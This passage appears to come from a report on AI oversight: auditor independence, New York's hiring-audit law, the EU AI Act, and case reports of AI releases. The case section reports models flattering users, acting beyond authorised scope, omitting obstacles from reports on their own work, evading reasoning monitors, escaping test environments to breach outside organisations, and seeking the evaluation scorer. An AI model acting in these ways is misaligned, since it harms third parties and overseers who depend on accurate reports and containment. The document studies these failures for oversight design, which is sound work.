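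## Who appoints the checker and who can stop a release

A checker who finds a fault has to report it, and someone with the power to act has to respond. Companies usually choose and pay the people who check their AI systems, which gives those people a reason to report good news. Some of the best evidence on whether this incentive changes what checkers report comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers could repeat the auditors' measurements and compare the results.

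### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

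Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough for a proper audit.
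- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned more.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many of these auditors probably skipped some of the measurements they reported.

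Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings in both groups. At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 7 per cent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors reported 73 per cent of readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent for the colleges.

The table covers all the pollutants. Its figures are approximate because they come from adding up the study's statistical estimates.

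| | Plant hired the auditor | Package of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Violations auditors reported for every 100 the colleges found | 35 | 86 |

The last row only approximates a catch rate, because any false alarms would raise it and a plant's pollution can change between two visits. Some false reporting continued under the package. Its auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the colleges.

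Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the package applied, so the difference can't be due to more honest firms joining the scheme. The firms could evidently measure pollution accurately, and they reported it more accurately when the package gave them reason to.

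About six months after the last audits, plants under the package also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

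Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. Below one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10 per cent. Plants cleaned up when an honest report could lead to their closure. Similarly, an accurate report on an AI system may change little unless the person who receives it can delay the release or withdraw the system.

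### Which parts of the package mattered

Every plant in the treated group got the whole package, so random assignment can't show how much each part contributed. There is some evidence that pay mattered, because reported pollution in the treated group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump in the comparison group. However, something else could have changed for the treated plants at the same time.

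There is also tentative evidence that backchecks worked on their own. After the colleges began visiting the comparison plants, auditors with a recently backchecked client reported more accurately at those plants.

The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing better work. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win more business even if someone occasionally repeated its readings. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit has a reason to skip measurements, no matter who appointed it.

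Moving the investment firm's validator into a separate department would therefore copy only part of the package. The firm could also have someone outside the drafting system's team assign her work and set her pay, allow enough hours for the tests, and ask a second validator to repeat one test in five without warning. The Gujarat programme cost about $1,300 a plant, and the researchers very tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300.

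A pollution reading is easier to repeat than most judgements about AI, because two people with the same instruments should get similar numbers. A second validator can rerun a test set but may reasonably disagree with the first about which failures matter. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Bias audits in New York City

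New York City began requiring audits of hiring software in July 2023 under Local Law 144. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must hire an independent auditor every year to test the software for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

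The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects people from that group by the rate for the most-selected group. If the software selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US discrimination rules treat a ratio below 0.8 as grounds for further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software without violating it, although other discrimination law still applies.

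The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates, including 11 that had posted both.

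The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its recruiters' role. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

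Under this rule, an employer may be able to avoid an audit by having a recruiter weigh the software's score against other factors, even if she follows the score almost every time. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such a recruiter could miss many of the software's errors.

The published audits were overwhelmingly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The software in the published audits may have been good, but an employer with a bad result may also prefer to risk a fine of at most $547,500 a year rather than publish evidence that someone could use to sue. The results resemble the pollution readings just under the limit, but here selective publication could produce the pattern even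 if every auditor was honest.

More audits have since appeared. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. Three firms produce more than half of the audits, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page by AI Audits USA, which sells audit services. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but add that US experience shows concern for reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

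In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement. The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA reports that state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. If all 17 were actual violations and included the one the city found, the city had caught about 6 per cent of them.

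In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt attribute the weak enforcement partly to incomplete records, few proactive checks and inadequate review of the bias audits. Both work for DCI Consulting, which is one of the three leading audit firms and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The city has agreed to adopt most of the state's recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more published audits, but the law would still let an employer keep using software that did badly in an audit.

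### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must among other things enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. For some biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

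Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions for effective challenge in bank guidance, but they are legally binding. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the first now apply from December 2027.

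In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise the Act for giving only the provider an explicit duty concerning automation bias, when the deployer controls the reviewer's workload and how she is held accountable. For example, a provider could display a clear warning to a reviewer whose employer gives her 40 seconds per case. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that two of the Act's articles, read together, give deployers a duty too, though a court might disagree.

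Laux and Ruschemeier reject the view that a provider can meet the awareness duty just by putting a notice on the screen, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never tests its warning can't know whether it has met that standard. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings gave only partial protection.

The two-person rule depends heavily on the two people working separately. Most of the hospital double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed would not have met that condition. In a police force, if the second person sees the first person's answer before looking at the images, the second signature could add little independent judgement.

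The Act also has an exemption that resembles New York's. A provider can decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, and no authority reviews that decision before launch. One valid reason is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment a person has already made, unless there is proper human review. But a reviewer may change a sound assessment after seeing the AI's answer, whatever the provider intended.

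What the person actually does matters more under EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court considered whether a loan decision had depended decisively on an automated score. If it had, the decision could count as automated even though someone at the bank had the formal power to decide otherwise. A company could therefore follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

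### Voluntary commitments

AI companies have also promised outside checks. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

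The table separates substantive duties, which require a result, from procedural ones, which require a step.

| Duty | Legally binding | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144: yearly audit and published results | Yes | Procedural, since no result rules out a tool |
| AI Act: effective human oversight | From December 2027 | Substantive, but with no set measure of effectiveness |
| AI Act: awareness of automation bias | From December 2027 | Procedural if a notice is enough, substantive if it has to work |
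| AI Act: two people confirm some biometric matches | From December 2027 | Procedural |
| AI Act: overseers with competence and authority | From December 2027 | Partly substantive, since they need real power to act |
| White House accord: controls, auditor and board committee | No | Procedural |
| Pledges to embed outside evaluators | No | Procedural unless their findings can change a release |

Embedded evaluators could get the deep access to a developer's systems that METR considers necessary. But they would still have a reason to soften their findings if the company chose them, paid them and could decline to renew their contract, which is the problem Duflo and colleagues studied. A stronger arrangement would have an outside body assign and pay the evaluators, and have others repeat some of their tests. It would also name someone outside the team launching the system who must delay the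 release if the evaluators find a specified fault.

### How anyone could prove that oversight failed

A regulator enforcing Article 14 needs evidence that a reviewer was biased. One bad approval is rarely enough, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists usually need many decisions to show a bias, and that recreating an oversight process as an experiment after a failure would probably be too slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the warnings reviewers received and the timestamps of their approvals. As in the Cigna case, the timestamps would be useful mainly if they showed very short reviews.

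The regulator also has to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider has promised that the women's selection rate will be at least 0.8 times the men's, and here it is 0.75 times. A reviewer might still consider the selection fair after reading the applications, and EU discrimination law would not bind her to the provider's threshold. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 1. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the reviewer missed an error or correctly dismissed a false alarm.

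Planted errors avoid some of these problems. If an employer changes an application so that a qualified candidate appears to lack a required licence, the employer knows the right answer before the reviewer sees the application. Forty such cases over several months would show whether the reviewer tends to follow wrong scores, and would cost far less than recreating the process after a lawsuit. Planted errors can't settle what counts as fair when reasonable people disagree.

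### Who takes the blame

Some critics think oversight duties can do harm even when everyone complies. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people can't reliably do what such policies ask of them, so the policies make a faulty system look acceptable and let the agencies and vendors responsible for it escape accountability. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but this person protects the system by absorbing the blame, even if she had little control over it.

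In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers, finds strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a person is involved, but much weaker evidence that the person reduces its risks. Patients may assume that a doctor who approves an AI's treatment plan can explain it or change it. If she can't do either, her approval gives them confidence they shouldn't have. The evidence on trust doesn't show how often reviewers get the blame. Showing that would take records of what happened after failures.

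The usual reply is that lawmakers can require oversight to work. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to the current state of research on how people use AI, so that providers and deployers have to keep up with it. They say that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be a "gold standard", but because of the cost, they doubt lawmakers will demand it for every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. That would be better than a warning alone, but a company could complete the checklist without learning how many errors its reviewers miss.

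Green's proposal is closer to this reply than his criticism suggests. He would require a government agency to show evidence that its form of human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and then to obtain public approval. Both sides therefore accept that an organisation should have to justify its reliance on a reviewer. Green would make this a condition of using the system, which gives the agency a stronger reason to find out whether its oversight works.

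A measured duty would also need to count the times reviewers wrongly overrule the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that, because Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, providers may design systems that encourage reviewers to overrule them too often. The deployer would pay for those mistakes, and an applicant could lose a job or a loan that the AI had rightly recommended.

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch would make it harder to blame them unfairly. Suppose a company's tests show that reviewers with 40 seconds a case catch 15 per cent of planted errors, while those with five minutes catch 70 per cent. If the company keeps the 40-second limit and a serious error escapes, its records will show that most reviewers would probably have missed it, and that a manager knew this when keeping the limit.

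## Case reports of approvals that failed and releases that were stopped

A case report follows one decision from the tests to the outcome. It can show how a check failed, for example whether the reviewers lacked a test, overrode a warning or never looked. Because organisations rarely publish reviews that went well, case reports can't show how often checks fail. If two companies each report three bad releases, one may have made thirty releases and the other three thousand. The people who write these reports also know how the decision turned out, and many work for the organisation that made it.

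### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

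The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
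|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | No objection reported |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

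None of these checks measured sycophancy. The expert testers came closest, but some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery as a problem. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good results elsewhere, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It has since described the decision as "the wrong call". Its account doesn't identify who made it.

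The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by users' ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both training and testing, so the test could miss a fault that the training had encouraged.

A direct test of sycophancy would probably have changed the outcome. A validator could write 200 messages in which someone announces a bad plan, such as resigning in the middle of an argument, and count how often the old and new versions endorse it. If the old version did so 20 times and the new one 50 times, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The managers would then have had a number, instead of a feeling, to weigh against the user ratings. OpenAI could have foreseen the need for such a test, because its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy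 in GPT-4o for some time. Some of its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have stopped the release on the testers' word alone. The company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but OpenAI didn't report how often testers felt uneasy about the ones that turned out well. OpenAI ignored a good warning if the testers rarely objected, but their doubts about this update carried little information if they objected to most of them. Delaying the release by a few days would have been a reasonable compromise, giving someone time to find out what was bothering the testers and write a test for it.

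Monitoring after the release worked much faster than the review had. The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full withdrawal, which took about a day. By then the update had gone out widely on ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither account estimates how many people followed bad advice.

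OpenAI promised several changes to its approval process:

- Someone must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests of sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
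- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Release notes explain known limitations, even for small updates. OpenAI had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The first change matters most because OpenAI had previously used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a release. The new rule gives a critic inside the company some of the influence that bank supervisors consider part of effective challenge, but it sets no passing score. OpenAI wrote its list of promises four days after the withdrawal began, so the list can't show whether the company kept them.

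### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

A later decision is some evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it would not release the model, after its own tests found problems with the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

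In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds details from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had and had not done.

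The last of these faults undermines sign-off. A person who approves an agent's work often relies on the agent's own summary because reading the full record takes too long. If the summary leaves out a step the agent took without permission, even a careful reader will approve the work.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to what Jain called laziness, giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles may also go beyond what the user allowed. If an organisation had averaged all its test results into one score, the gain in persistence might have hidden the loss in obedience. Setting a separate limit for each serious failure, as the validator did for the company briefs, prevents that.

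Outsiders can't judge how close the decision was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the Journal did not say which ones. These reports also don't give the scores or the level needed to pass. They depend heavily on Jain, who speaks for a company with a reason to appear careful. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a different newspaper, the New York Times, for the same basic explanation, that the model didn't meet safety standards.

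On the other hand, a company gives up a lot if it shelves a model just to look careful. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want a new product to show. The decision is therefore better evidence that a check works than a promise or a policy would be.

OpenAI itself had the authority to stop the release, and could also have chosen to release the model with the same test results. The reports don't state which person or committee made the decision, or whether anyone in the company argued for going ahead. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral". He gives the company credit for it but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

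Also, nobody can confirm that stopping the release was right. A released model's faults eventually show in use, but nobody finds out what a withheld model would have done, so a justified stop and a false alarm look the same in the record. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the tests and letting outside evaluators repeat them on the shelved model.

InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Journal's report, says that OpenAI planned to study the causes of the problems and use GPT-6.1 Astra as a base for further training and new models in the GPT-6 series.

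### What OpenAI released seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before the stock market debut of its rival Anthropic, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI therefore had strong commercial reasons not to hold back a second model, though this doesn't show that it relaxed its standards.

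The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the summary of the safety report published with the new model. According to the summary, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", apparently OpenAI's name for this fault.

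Jain gave two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, one of which was that the model reported its own work poorly. The released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may have this fault to a much smaller degree, or the two sets of tests may have measured different things. OpenAI didn't publish its standard for release in September, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

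The new model's good results also deserve somewhat less trust because, according to the same summary, it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that when tests become more misleading and models face harder situations, merely matching an earlier model's scores means losing ground. The scores alone can't confirm that judgement about the trend, but it suggests that "no worse than the last model" is a weak standard for approval when the new model is better at recognising tests.

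Because OpenAI published the weakness, a person who signs off on the model's work can allow for it. They can ask the model what obstacles it met, then check the answer against the record of its actions instead of its summary. The release notes for the GPT-4o update contained too little detail for reviewers to allow for that model's faults in the same way.

### Tests that reached real organisations

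Both Astra decisions concerned what a model did in tests. In 2026 companies also disclosed tests in which the setup failed and models that should have been confined to an exercise acted on real organisations.

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, gained internet access and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April.

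Validators normally check whether a model behaves as it should and assume that the test environment works as intended. These incidents were failures to validate the environment. Someone should have confirmed before the first run that nothing a model did inside the environment could affect anyone outside it.

Testers could check the environment's isolation by having a person inside it try to contact a computer that the testers own. If the message arrives, the environment isn't isolated. The attempt serves as a planted error for the setup. It takes minutes, and the testers can repeat it whenever someone changes the configuration. It would work well for finding a connection left open by mistake, which is the kind of fault that "misconfigured" suggests.

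It would be less reliable against models that find their own way out of the environment, as OpenAI's did. An environment can block every ordinary connection and still have a weakness that only a skilled attacker would find. If a model has strong hacking skills, the validation has to include a determined escape attempt by people or software at least as capable. The testers also need an alarm that automatically stops the run when any traffic leaves, because the model may later find a way out that they missed.

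Reviewers could not have relied on reading the agents' messages. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. A person reading one per minute would need about 29 weeks of full-time work to finish. According to OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI, which was running the test, found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

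METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The scoring rule was therefore part of the risk as well as the measurement, because a test that rewards a model for a high score and attaches no other consequences to its actions gives it a reason to look for the scorer, wherever it might be.

OpenAI later said it believed, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the models were more dangerous in the test than they would have been in those products. Testers often remove safeguards to better measure what a model can do without them, but this leaves the test environment as the main barrier. OpenAI was also responsible for the incident and ran the retrospective tests already knowing what the models had done. Its claim would be stronger if an outside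 group had chosen the scenarios.

None of these accounts identifies anyone who approved the test setup. Release approval may have come too late to help, because companies usually treat testing as a step before release. But a test in which a model can reach other organisations exposes them to the model just as a release would, so the test needs its own sign-off from someone who has seen the isolation results.

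OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, monitoring of all the models' actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also treats containing models during research as a separate stage from testing them for internal use and protecting the public after release.

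On 1 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was making its test environments harder to escape, but on 20 September an agent in a training run that was meant to be offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused work with its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed training only after cutting off their internet access. Fixes to a test environment evidently need the same hidden tests as fixes to a model.

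### Invented citations under a professional's signature

Sign-off can also fail on a document short enough for one person to check in full. Language models sometimes invent court cases, books and quotations, and professionals have signed documents that contain them.

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023 one of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a filing in a New York federal court. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without looking up the cases it cited, and several did not exist. The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find those cases. When the judge ordered copies, the two lawyers submitted more text from ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He put much of the blame on their failure to admit the problem once others had raised it.

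In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. A lawyer who fails to do so can be penalized, but LoDuca's approval was still a formality. He assumed that Schwartz, a colleague he had known for years, had checked the work. Schwartz in turn assumed that the cases had been checked because ChatGPT had generated assurances that they were genuine.

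Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. That October, the Associated Press reported that the report cited academic work that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and a corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system.

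Deloitte's review missed the errors, and the department accepted the report without catching them. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed them because the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He knew the literature well enough to find the false reference odd. To most readers, an invented reference with a plausible title, a real author and a year looks real.

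The department said the corrections did not change the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, but the department had commissioned the report and Deloitte had written it, so both had an interest in saying so. To check the claim, an independent reader would need to see what evidence remained for each recommendation without the false sources.

A junior employee without Rudge's expertise can catch an invented source by looking up each reference in a library catalogue or legal database. Checking 150 references at two minutes each would take five hours, a small expense compared with a contract of that size. Software could do most of the checking and pass on only the references it can't find. Either way, the organisation should record which references someone opened.

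Looking up the title catches only sources that don't exist. A model can also cite a real judgment for something the judge never said. A reviewer can catch that only by reading the relevant passage, which takes longer and requires some understanding of the subject. An organisation that automates title lookups may come to trust its references more and so read fewer of the passages they cite.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of professional failures. Because the database includes only cases in which a judge addressed the problem in a decision, it omits false citations that an opponent spotted and allowed to be quietly corrected, as well as those that nobody looked up.

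500 decisions would imply about 1,000 such filings if courts had addressed half of them, or 10,000 if they had addressed one in twenty. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Growth in the database is hard to interpret too, because it could come from wider use of AI, more careless lawyers or more suspicious judges.

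To measure the rate, researchers could draw a random sample of filings from one court and look up every citation, including unchallenged ones, much as Worledge and colleagues rechecked default judgments. The sample would also include filings whose false citations a lawyer had found and removed before signing, but only the lawyer's earlier drafts would show this.
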